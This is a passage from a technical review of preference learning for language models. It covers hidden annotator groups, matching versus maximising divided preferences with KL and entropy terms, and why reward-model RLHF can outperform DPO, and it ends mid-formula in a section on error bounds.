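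They looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for each group of respondents from its answers, then calculated the Borda count under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution could change the ranking in 306 questions and the top answer in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one answer to another was enough to change the ranking. The data were multiple-choice answers rather than comparisons of chatbot responses, but the results suggest that the effect can occur without contrived preferences.

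### Looking for hidden groups

Dumoulin and colleagues tried to separate the two annotators without knowing who had made each choice. They trained two copies of the starting model together and predicted each choice as a weighted average of the copies' Luce probabilities. In the one-dimensional test, each copy recovered one annotator's peak. The approach failed with the sentence data, and it requires the developer to know the number of groups in advance. A later method, *MiCRo* (2025), lets the groups' weights vary with the prompt, but the developer still sets the number of groups.

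No method can identify the two customers from the coffee data. The data give three win rates, but a model of two customers has five unknowns: two ratios of strengths for each person and the share of comparisons that each answered. The same win rates also fit one person with p* = (0.31, 0.38, 0.31). Five drinks would give ten win rates and nine unknowns. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two Bradley-Terry groups can then be recovered, except in a negligible set of special cases. Their theorem assumes that there are exactly two groups and that the developer knows every win rate exactly. A text dataset that compares most pairs once is far from meeting the second assumption.

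Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without such assumptions, no method can recover the order of average rewards for every possible population from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for collecting ternary preferences, in which annotators judge three responses instead of two.

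*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that asking the same person twice also helps. An even split between two responses could mean that everyone chooses at random, that two halves of the population firmly disagree, or that nobody has a preference but the form forced them to pick. Anonymous forced choices look identical in all three cases, though a developer might respond to them differently, by averaging out the noise, personalising the model or asking for clarification, respectively. Repeating the question helps identify lasting disagreement, and letting people abstain helps identify missing preferences.

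In the coffee example, two judgements of cold against hot disagree 50% of the time if the café asks a randomly drawn customer each time, but only 12% of the time if it asks the same customer twice. One person with p* = (0.31, 0.38, 0.31) would contradict themselves 50% of the time. The test treats a person's two answers as independent, so people who remember their earlier answer would make disagreement look more stable than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

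*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) keeps annotators anonymous and uses the time they take to answer. It relies on a psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, so people with strong preferences tend to decide faster. Response times could therefore restore some of the information about preference strength that the Borda count loses, but the method assumes that all annotators need the same amount of evidence before they answer.

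### Using annotators' identities

If the developer knows who made each choice, the simplest remedy is to give the reward model that information. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest using annotator IDs, or covariates such as age and location where these predict people's tastes.

Shirali and colleagues instead use annotators' identities to train a single model for everyone, with the goal of maximizing average reward. Knowing which pairs of judgements came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. For an exact method, they collect a judgement from every group on each pair and keep only the pairs on which all groups agree. This works because the odds of a unanimous choice are the product of each group's odds. The two coffee drinkers agree on lukewarm over cold 22% of the time and on cold over lukewarm 12% of the time. The ratio before rounding is 1.79, which equals 0.25²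 / (0.70 × 0.05) and gives the difference in total reward.

The drawback is that the developer discards the other 66% of these judgements. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, every loss of this direct kind must discard all disagreements to reach the right answer. They tested the method with Llama-3-8B and three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with ordinary pooling. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the results may be more practical.

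Personalised models avoid averaging annotators' preferences. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable for each user and condition both the reward model and the policy on it. They report more accurate rewards on datasets built to contain diverse preferences.

Evidence from ordinary data is less encouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) adds terms for each user to a shared reward. On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, these terms did not reliably improve predictions. A follow-up test planted two groups with opposite preferences in the same data, and the method recovered them at every strength tested. The method can therefore find clear differences of this kind, but the differences between real users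 may be weaker or take another form.

Suitable data are also scarce. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few preference datasets have several annotators per item and keep their individual labels. MultiPref does both, with four annotations for each of 10,461 comparisons. In PRISM, no two people judge the same item, and HelpSteer2 publishes only combined scores without annotator identities.

### Learning a range of rewards

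Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, a remedy that doesn't require annotators' identities. Their reward model outputs a distribution over possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values.

They tested both versions on a dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without labels showing the models which was which. Both versions' results revealed the mixture. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data.

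The next test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response to a jailbreak above a safe one, and how accurately it predicted which response to an ordinary prompt people found more helpful. The cautious versions score each response by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
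|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range did not help by itself, since both new models did worse than the standard one until they scored responses cautiously. Cautious scoring suits this case because a very harmful response should lose even if it is helpful, but it would make the coffee problem worse. Lukewarm coffee is the only drink that neither customer strongly dislikes, so a cautious score would favour it even more. The method also treats the rewards of the two responses as independent, so it cannot represent the fact that the people who like cold coffee are the ones who dislike hot coffee.

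### What the density-estimation view adds

The problem can be stated without the density-estimation view. Siththaranjan et al. and Shirali et al. work entirely with rewards, and they prove more about pooled training than Dumoulin et al. do. Both views also allow mixture models, which use several distributions in the density-estimation view and several reward functions in the reward view.

The accounts suggest different targets for a single model serving both customers. In the density-estimation view, the natural target is the average of the two distributions. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward, which here means averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. The last row of the table shows that average after it is exponentiated and normalised.

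| Method of combining the two customers | Cold | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of their distributions | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Bradley-Terry fit to pooled choices | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Average of their rewards | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Lukewarm coffee is the right choice by the standard of average reward, and pooled training slightly underrates it. Choosing it is reasonable if the café must serve everyone the same drink, since it spares each customer the one they dislike most. But pooled training is seriously wrong if the target is the average distribution, as it is in the density-estimation view. Shirali and colleagues' method would correct the pooled fit towards the last row, which is further from that target.

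Pooled comparisons can rank a compromise first even when it has the lowest average reward. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common groups of readers. The first gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second swaps the rewards for long and short summaries, and the third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of pooled comparisons against each alternative, so they rank first. Under both accounts this ranking is a mistake, though a small one unless the policy step maximises the reward without a penalty.

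The result of averaging rewards also depends on how consistently people choose. If the iced-coffee drinker chose with half as much noise, the reward gaps inferred from those choices would double, and cold would have the highest average reward. If a developer averages distributions instead, each customer contributes half of the probability, however decisive their choices are. But this average is a natural target only if the model should reproduce a split in people's preferences instead of choosing the best compromise.

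## Matching a divided preference or maximising it

Suppose a user asks what to cook tonight, and 60% of annotators prefer "curry" to "pasta". A model that maximises reward always suggests curry, while one that reproduces the annotators' preferences suggests pasta 40% of the time. Better data cannot settle which is right, even if the reward model captures the split perfectly. The choice between the reward-maximisation and density-estimation views therefore changes what the model is trained to do as well as how the training is described.

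### Four objectives applied to the same split

A 60–40 preference for curry over pasta corresponds to a difference in Bradley-Terry rewards of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the odds of curry against pasta are the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 58, so a reference model that suggests both dishes equally often becomes one that suggests curry 98% of the time. With β = 1 the multiplier is only 1.5, so a reference model that suggests curry 10% of the time becomes one that suggests it 14% of the time, keeping most of its original bias.

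Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1 makes the optimal model's probabilities proportional to e^r, which gives a 60–40 split from any starting point. The table shows how often the optimal model suggests curry.

| Objective | Reference at 50% curry | Reference at 10% curry | Reference at 90% curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 98% | 86% | 99.8% |
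| KL penalty, β = 1 | 60% | 14% | 93% |
| Entropy bonus of weight 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A developer who knew the reference model's odds could choose β to offset them. If the reference model starts at 10% curry, β = 0.156 raises that to 60%. But the same β raises 90% to 99%, and one training run applies it to many prompts with different starting odds.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80–20 preference between two responses becomes output probabilities of 99.9999% and 0.0001%. At 0.01, even a 52–48 preference between two synonyms would become 99.97% and 0.03%. These figures assume a reference model that gives both options equal probability, rewards on the original Bradley-Terry scale, and training that reaches its optimum. The last two assumptions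 often fail.

### Deriving a bonus that matches preferences

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for an objective whose optimum reproduces the reward model's preferences. (This is not the group that developed direct imitation learning.) They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the trained model gives minority preferences almost no weight. They attribute this mainly to the reference model. If it gives nearly all the probability to one of two responses, the trained model does too, almost regardless of the reward. A small β can also cause collapse, they add, even with an accurate reward model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for a model that favours the preferred response more often than people do.

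The derivation starts with an unknown bonus R that depends only on a response's probability. For a single prompt, training maximises

Σ πᵢ (rᵢ + R(πᵢ)),

where the probabilities πᵢ add up to one. At the optimum, a small change in any probability must have the same effect, so

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ R′(πᵢ) = constant.

Matching preferences means that πᵢ is proportional to e^(rᵢ), or equivalently that rᵢ = log πᵢ + constant. Substituting this gives

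R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constant C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score. The last term averages to C₂ times the number of possible responses, which is also the same for every policy. Only −log π affects the optimum, and its average is the entropy. The entropy's weight must be exactly 1, because a weight of 0.1 would raise preferences to the tenth power, just as β = 0.1 does.

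Xiao and colleagues also prove the converse, that this bonus always produces a match. Their proof is the identity behind the Bayesian account, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every response the same probability. We can therefore describe preference matching as KL-penalised reward maximisation with an unusual reference model. Replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family does not remove the influence of an ordinary reference model.

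The paper extends the result to choice models that replace e^r with another increasing function g(r), but the proof has a gap. It treats dividing every g(r) by the same total as equivalent to subtracting a constant from every reward, which is true only when g is exponential. With g(r) = r and rewards of 3 and 1, the target split is 75–25, but the proposed bonus gives 100–0.

### Adapting the method to text

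The entropy bonus had to be changed before it worked on text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Natural text usually has low perplexity. For OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, perplexity was about 2,344 with the entropy bonus and 7 with the KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B the figures were 7.15 and 5.48, but one of the Llama samples was only the word "thank", repeated. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, and a reward model trained on sensible text may not score the meaningless ones low enough.

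Their conditional version uses the entropy bonus for responses to which the reference model gives at least a threshold probability, and the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 for the rest. At the optimum, responses that meet the threshold have probabilities proportional to e^r, so their relative probabilities match the reward model's preferences. Responses below it have probabilities proportional to π_ref · e^r, which keeps nonsense rare.

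They trained both models on a public dialogue dataset with 112,000 training examples, using 40% of the data for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. To measure matching, they generated two responses to each test prompt and calculated the first one's share of the pair's total probability under the trained model. They compared that share with the reward model's probability that the first response would win. The average KL divergence between the two is the preference-matching divergence. These are the results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1:

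| Method | Preference-matching divergence | Average length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

Xiao and colleagues report improvements of 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, but the OPT figure comes from runs at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the best improvement for OPT was 24%. They divided the learned reward by β before training, so at β = 0.1 the target for a 60–40 split is 98–2, and matching it is almost the same as maximising.

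Even the improved Llama model, with a divergence of 1.57, was far from matching people's preferences. A model that answers 98–2 when people split 60–40 has a divergence of only 0.43. To reach 1.57, a model would have to be completely certain of a response with a 21% chance of winning. Much of the mismatch may come from length, since responses of different lengths can have extremely different probabilities. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the reference model's share for one response was usually close to 0 or 1.

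The method also reduced entropy, although it began as an entropy bonus, and the thresholds are the likely reason. At most ten whole responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.1 or more, so the thresholds make practical sense only for single tokens, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 over many tokens below the threshold. If rewards are equal, the common token's weight rises from 0.4 to 1, which raises its probability to 0.625. The method would therefore favour tokens that were already common. It would also encourage longer responses, because every token above the threshold can add to the bonus.

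### Separating diversity from the reference model

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but control its influence separately. The KL penalty combines two terms, the entropy of the trained model and its cross-entropy with the reference model, H(π, π_ref), which is the average of −log π_ref over the trained model's responses. Their method, soft preference learning, gives each term its own weight:

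E[r] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref).

The optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · e^(r/α). Setting α = β gives the usual KL penalty, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the unconditional method of Xiao and colleagues. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a model that starts at 10% curry ends at 55%, close to the annotators' 60% but still slightly biased towards the reference model. Slocum and colleagues also derive a version of DPO with separate weights, which needs no reinforcement learning.

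They compared soft preference learning with ordinary DPO sampled at a higher temperature, a common way to increase variety by flattening each token's probabilities. In chat tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure, and it beat every alternative sampling method in six of them. Raising α works like raising the temperature over whole responses, so more probable responses stay more probable than less probable ones. Raising the temperature token by token soon produced non-words.

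More variety helped with hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest GSM8K problems, soft preference learning solved 10% more than DPO when both had 128 attempts, and it equalled DPO's result with only 84. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. These results support a weaker preference for the majority more than they support exact matching. One setting that did fairly well throughout, α = 0.12 with β = 0.1, would still turn a 60–40 split in preferences into about 97–3.

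Slocum and colleagues found the best overall performance at settings between the usual penalty and α = 1. They suggest that noise in the data may be one reason, since favouring the majority can cancel out random mistakes. Another may be the reference model's weaker influence, which leaves more probability for implausible text.

### Matching opinions instead of individual responses

Both methods match preferences between individual responses, which can give the wrong balance of opinions. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a curry suggestion and 100 ways to word a pasta suggestion, and every curry answer beats every pasta answer 60% of the time. The entropy bonus makes each curry answer 1.5 times as likely as each pasta answer, so the model suggests curry 94% of the time. With a KL penalty at β = 1 and a reference model that divides its probability evenly between the dishes, the model would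 suggest curry 60% of the time, matching the preference, however many wordings curry had.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear in answers to a prompt. Training then maximises the usual KL-penalised objective while keeping the mix of perspectives close to the specified one. They prove that the optimum changes the share of each perspective but keeps the reward-tilted distribution within it. In the cooking example, the model could suggest curry 60% of the time while still preferring the better-written curry answers.

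In practice, a second language model judges which perspective each answer expresses. In experiments, the method raised the reward on one dimension of cultural values while moving the balance of views on another dimension closer to its target. It does not derive the right balance from people's comparisons, so the developer still has to decide whether to aim for 60–40.

### Tastes, facts and safety rules

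For matters of taste, matching keeps minority preferences visible. If a model that answers millions of people maximises instead, a small majority for curry could remove pasta from almost everyone's suggestions. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four answers receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. They argue that a model which gives the leading answer 99% of the time could reinforce the dominant view.

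But matching does not maximise the number of satisfied users. If 60% of users want curry and 40% want pasta, always suggesting curry pleases 60% of them. Suggesting curry 60% of the time and pasta 40% of the time pleases only 52%, because the model often gives each group the other group's favourite. Matching does better when users can ask again. After two independent suggestions, 76% of users have seen their favourite, including 64% of those who want pasta, who would never see it if the model always suggested curry.

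Voting theory also offers an argument for the majority choice. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every alternative in a majority vote, and many theorists think a voting method should always choose it if it exists. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, treat this as a desirable property of training. They also study preference matching as a way to respect diversity, but the two aims conflict. In a 60–40 split for curry, curry is the Condorcet winner, so the model should choose it every time under the first aim but only 60% of the time under preference matching.

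Shi and colleagues studied training as a game in which two copies of a model compete for annotators' preferences. Such games can always return the Condorcet winner if there is one, and suitable games give a mixture of responses if there is none. However, no smooth scoring rule based only on the preference between two responses can guarantee exact matching in general. A rule that also depends on the number of possible responses could do so, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

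A model that knows what a user wants does not have to choose between maximising and matching. It can suggest pasta to someone who has asked for pasta, whatever the majority prefers. A one-sided default would then do less harm, but Dierking and colleagues found that training can also weaken the model's ability to follow a user's stated preference. They trained three models towards one side of cultural-value questions, such as individual autonomy against group loyalty. As training continued, the models became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to, mainly because they no longer recognised which answer expressed it. Extra training on recognising the answers restored much of the ability and left the default mostly unchanged. In the main experiments, the training data all favoured one side, so a 60–40 split might do less damage.

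Factual questions call for different treatment. Suppose each annotator independently picks the right answer 60% of the time. The majority of 101 such annotators is right about 98% of the time, but a model that matches their choices is wrong 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dialogue dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If many annotators share a misconception, however, their errors are not independent. If 60% hold the misconception and the rest answer correctly, a model that maximises reward could always repeat the misconception, while one that matches their choices would be right 40% of the time. Neither result is satisfactory, and the better remedy is more reliable evidence about the answer.

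Matching can also help to express uncertainty, but only if someone can see the probabilities. In multiple-choice tests, Slocum and colleagues found that DPO made the model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers were correct, and that a higher α made them a better one. A user who receives a single answer doesn't see these probabilities, and would learn more from "probably A, but the evidence is mixed" than from a model that confidently answers B 40% of the time. Disagreement among annotators is also a poor measure of the chance that an answer is correct. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* instead proposes further training on questions and answers from the relevant field.

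A split vote among annotators should not decide how often a model breaks a safety rule. If annotators prefer refusing a dangerous request to answering it by only 60–40, a model that matches this preference gives the dangerous answer 40% of the time. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, setting β = 0.1 lowers this to about 1.7%, and lowering it to one in a million requires β of about 0.03. It is simpler to give forbidden answers zero probability in the target, as in the earlier example of swearing. Annotators may still disagree about which requests are dangerous, but the developer needs to settle that when writing the rule.

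The right β therefore depends on why people disagree. If the reference model gives the responses equal probability and the rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, β = 1 preserves a difference in taste, while a much smaller value suits random errors about facts. Asking the same annotators twice can help distinguish the two. Any single β will be wrong for some prompts. Xiao and colleagues require matching only where there is no single correct answer, although they tested it on a general dialogue dataset. Sorting prompts this way is difficult because disagreement about one prompt can reflect both taste and error. For example, the best way to reduce income inequality depends partly on people's values and partly on the effects of each policy.

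## Whether a separate reinforcement learning stage is worth having

In the density-estimation view, the developer can fit a language model directly to people's comparisons, much as DPO does. The standard pipeline instead fits a reward model to the comparisons and uses it to score new samples from the language model. This longer route usually produces better models, even though people contribute nothing after the comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe this puzzle in terms of information theory. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and scoring new samples with it adds none.

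### When both routes lead to the same model

Swamy and colleagues prove that the detour makes no difference under ideal conditions. Suppose the reward model and the language model are equally expressive, so that every available reward function is the log probability of some available language model. The best-fitting reward is then log π̂, where π̂ is the language model that fits the comparisons best. If the second stage maximises reward plus entropy, its objective is

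E_π[log π̂(y)] + H(π) = −KL(π || π̂),

which is highest when π = π̂. The second stage therefore ends at the model that the developer could have fitted directly. In the toy case, both routes give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) if the observed win rates are accurate, and both copy the same errors if they are not.

This proof holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible responses, but it assumes perfect optimisation at both stages. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty gives the equivalence with DPO described earlier, provided the language model can represent the exact optimum.

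A similar result applies to SPIN, which treats human-written answers as winners and the model's own samples as losers. With a linear loss, its average update is the same as in supervised training on the human answers alone, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own samples.

### The gap in practice

The first comparisons were between DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, which repeatedly samples responses and limits how far each update can change the policy. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO could beat PPO. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better than DPO on safety and programming tasks when it had a perfect reward signal, and Ivison and colleagues found that PPO could beat DPO with a good learned reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues,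 2025) attributes the conflict to the quality of the reward. The reward model in the 2023 test started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data.

Other work in 2024 compared on-policy with offline training and mostly favoured on-policy methods, but researchers explained the advantage differently. According to Swamy and colleagues, Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves, while Song and colleagues pointed to gaps in the offline data. Tajwar and colleagues argued that on-policy training helps when the highest-scoring responses lie outside the dataset.

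A comparison of PPO with DPO varies both the algorithm and the data. Swamy and colleagues kept the algorithm the same by using the DPO loss for both routes, training Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For the direct route, they trained the language model on a set of comparisons between summaries. For the longer route, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, drew 25 summaries of each post from the language model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the winner and loser of a new comparison. Both routes used the same settings and the same number of updates.

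With GPT-4o as the judge, the method with a separate reinforcement learning stage had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with a smaller dataset. Sampling error on 600 test posts is about 2 points, which is too small to explain the difference. On-policy training also improved a model that had already gone through DPO, without any new human judgements.

### Why a checker may be easier to learn

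One explanation is that a model that checks answers well is often simpler than one that writes them well, so it takes fewer comparisons to learn. To judge paths through a maze, a reward model only needs to learn that a path must reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Once the simple rule is learned, a program can use it to work out the turns without any more human comparisons.

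The difficulty for a language model is that early tokens affect which later tokens are likely. Suppose a response has two tokens, and its reward r is ln 9 if the second is "yes" and 0 otherwise. The reference model starts with X or Y equally often. Its second token is "yes" half of the time after X and a tenth of the time after Y. The average of e^r is 5 after X and 1.8 after Y, so at β = 1 the optimal policy starts with X 74% of the time. A reward model can ignore the first token, but DPO has to learn a preference for X from the comparisons. Shi and colleagues show that the reward mixes with the reference model's probabilities in this way at every token of a longer response.

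Swamy and colleagues argue that fitting a reward function first can help even when the reward model and the policy have equal expressive power. In their account, neural networks that could represent complicated functions still tend to learn simple ones from fewer examples, and the optimal policy for a simple reward function can have complicated token probabilities. Fitting the reward first therefore restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO would do equally well if it could search only those policies, but Swamy and colleagues know of no convenient way to impose that restriction.

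### Testing the explanation

Nearly tripling the training data by adding prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that on-policy samples do more than give the optimiser extra examples. Swamy and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from reward models making better use of varied data. They built a narrower dataset from the instruction-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, and a round of on-policy training still improved the DPO model.

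However, on-policy training that started from the instruction-tuned model now only matched offline DPO. The researchers expected this, because both methods were learning from the same model's samples. The result still suggests that part of the original gap came from the source of the offline responses, not from the difficulty of learning a policy.

Other results fit their explanation better. Separate reward models predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), and were better at picking good summaries from a batch. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as those as large as the policy, so judging summaries seems fairly simple.

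They also tested tasks on which the gap should disappear. A model writing two-word summaries has little need to plan ahead, and the gain from on-policy training fell to about 1 point. In a second task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A checker has to know the reference, and a writer who knew it could copy it. On-policy training brought no gain on this task.

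Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible causes. Two-word summaries leave fewer distinct samples to choose from. No reward model can determine the reference summary for a new post, so the ROUGE-L result may show only that an inaccurate reward model does not help. If the explanation is right, the gap should also close once there are enough comparisons, but it did not close in the range tested. Swamy and colleagues infer that learning to write summaries directly would take far more data than they had.

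### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. The paper therefore rejects a simpler version of this explanation, in which DPO's implicit reward is inaccurate because the first skill requires the second. It proves that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers rises by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 148, so a model that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a correct answer would still almost never produce one.

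An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles showed that a language model can learn to recognize correct answers without being able to generate them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After Pythia-1B was trained, its implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the same language model could not generate a single correct route.

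Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens. They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both were always right on the original wordings, but on paraphrases the separate reward model was still always right and the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward adds up token probabilities, and making one token more likely can make a synonym less likely. Likelihood displacement under DPO has a similar cause.

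In tests on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models trained on general chat did better than implicit rewards on paraphrased and translated responses. Implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both.

These results do not refute the main hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues, which concerns how much data a policy needs, not whether a model that ranks answers well can also write them. The results do give another reason why a separate reward model can be more accurate, though it may not hold in every domain.

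### When the models are too limited

The advantage can also reverse. Shi and colleagues compared the routes with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but allowed either model to be too limited for its task. They measured success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the optimum** | Both routes reach it | DPO does at least as well |
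| **Language model cannot** | The reward-model route does at least as well | Either can win |

When only the language model is limited, training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning works better than DPO. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy the language model can represent, while DPO finds the one that best fits the preference data. On-policy DPO does not always close this gap. When only the reward model is limited, DPO works better because errors in the reward model's scores pass into the policy. When both models have exactly the same limits, the two methods perform equally well, and on-policy DPO can outperform both. In this theory, however, on-policy DPO receives true preferences for its new samples, which provide more information than a learned reward model can.

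Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, with another model as the true reward. They limited the language model by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by freezing all but its last parts. The results matched the table. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did as data became scarcer.

Their theory of small datasets assumes that only k of d features affect the reward. The squared error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n for the reward model and d / n for DPO, where n is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features of which 5% matter, these are about 1,700/n and 4,096/n, ignoring constants. The proof is for two-token responses. The faster rate also depends on an estimator that limits how many features it uses, and this estimator is generally hard to compute. For a more practical estimator,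 the error bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so it does not establish an advantage over DPO on large datasets.

### Deriving the longer route from density estimation

*Beyond RLHF* arrives at the reward-model approach without assuming that the goal is to maximise reward. It instead assumes that annotators choose a response y with probability proportional to π*(y)^γ, where π* is the ideal language model, and derives three training objectives from this assumption.

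Preference maximum likelihood fits the language model directly. Its loss for each comparison is −log σ(γ log π(winner) − γ log π(loser)), plus a penalty β KL(π || π_ref). The reference model appears only in the penalty, which the program estimates from fresh samples. DPO instead puts the reference model inside the logistic function.

Preference distillation first fits a reward model, then trains the language model to reproduce the reward model's predicted win rates. In the toy case, the language model would learn that A beats B two thirds of the time, instead of learning from a single label marking A as the winner.

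The reverse-KL objective also uses a reward model, and maximises

E[r] + γ H(π) − β KL(π || π_ref).

This is the usual RLHF objective with an added entropy term. When γ = 1 and β = 0, it is the same as the preference-matching objective of Xiao and colleagues.

A penalty towards the reference model should fade as data accumulate, as the influence of a prior does, and the argument for the entropy term is that it makes this possible. In RLHF, a fixed β leaves the reference model's influence in place however many comparisons there are, so the trained model underfits. If β shrinks towards zero instead, the optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. With the entropy term, β can fall to zero and the optimum becomes proportional to e^(r/γ), which is π* if the reward is accurate.

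An intermediate β can sometimes avoid both problems. In the toy case, β = 0.65 gives about (0.60, 0.31, 0.09), very close to p*. This value works because the reference model happens to err in almost the opposite direction to the annotator's preferences, but no single β will work for every prompt. In a simulation in *Beyond RLHF* with ten prompts and ten possible responses, RLHF's error levelled off above zero even with the best β for each sample size, while the error of the corrected objective kept shrinking.

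This is a defect in RLHF only for someone who wants to reproduce π*, not for a developer who wants the single best answer.

### Coverage and the error bounds

Offline training can go wrong on responses that the dataset does not cover. In the earlier example, the dataset compared only A with B, and the model (0.1, 0.075, 0.825) fitted those comparisons perfectly by moving probability to C. A KL penalty estimated from fresh samples discourages this, because the model now produces C most of the time and each C adds a penalty of β ln(0.825/0.5), or 0.50 at β = 1. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that DPO needs broader coverage than on-policy methods because it lacks this penalty on fresh samples.

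The error bounds in *Beyond RLHF* include a coverage coefficient, C. A candidate's squared reward errors on the ideal model's responses are at most C times its squared errors on the dataset's responses. If the ideal model always writes a kind of response that makes up only 1% of the dataset, C could be 100.

Let Π be the set of candidate language models and R the set of candidate reward models. Leaving out constants, the bounds on the forward KL from π* to the trained model are

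direct fit: C_Π ln|Π| / (γ² n)

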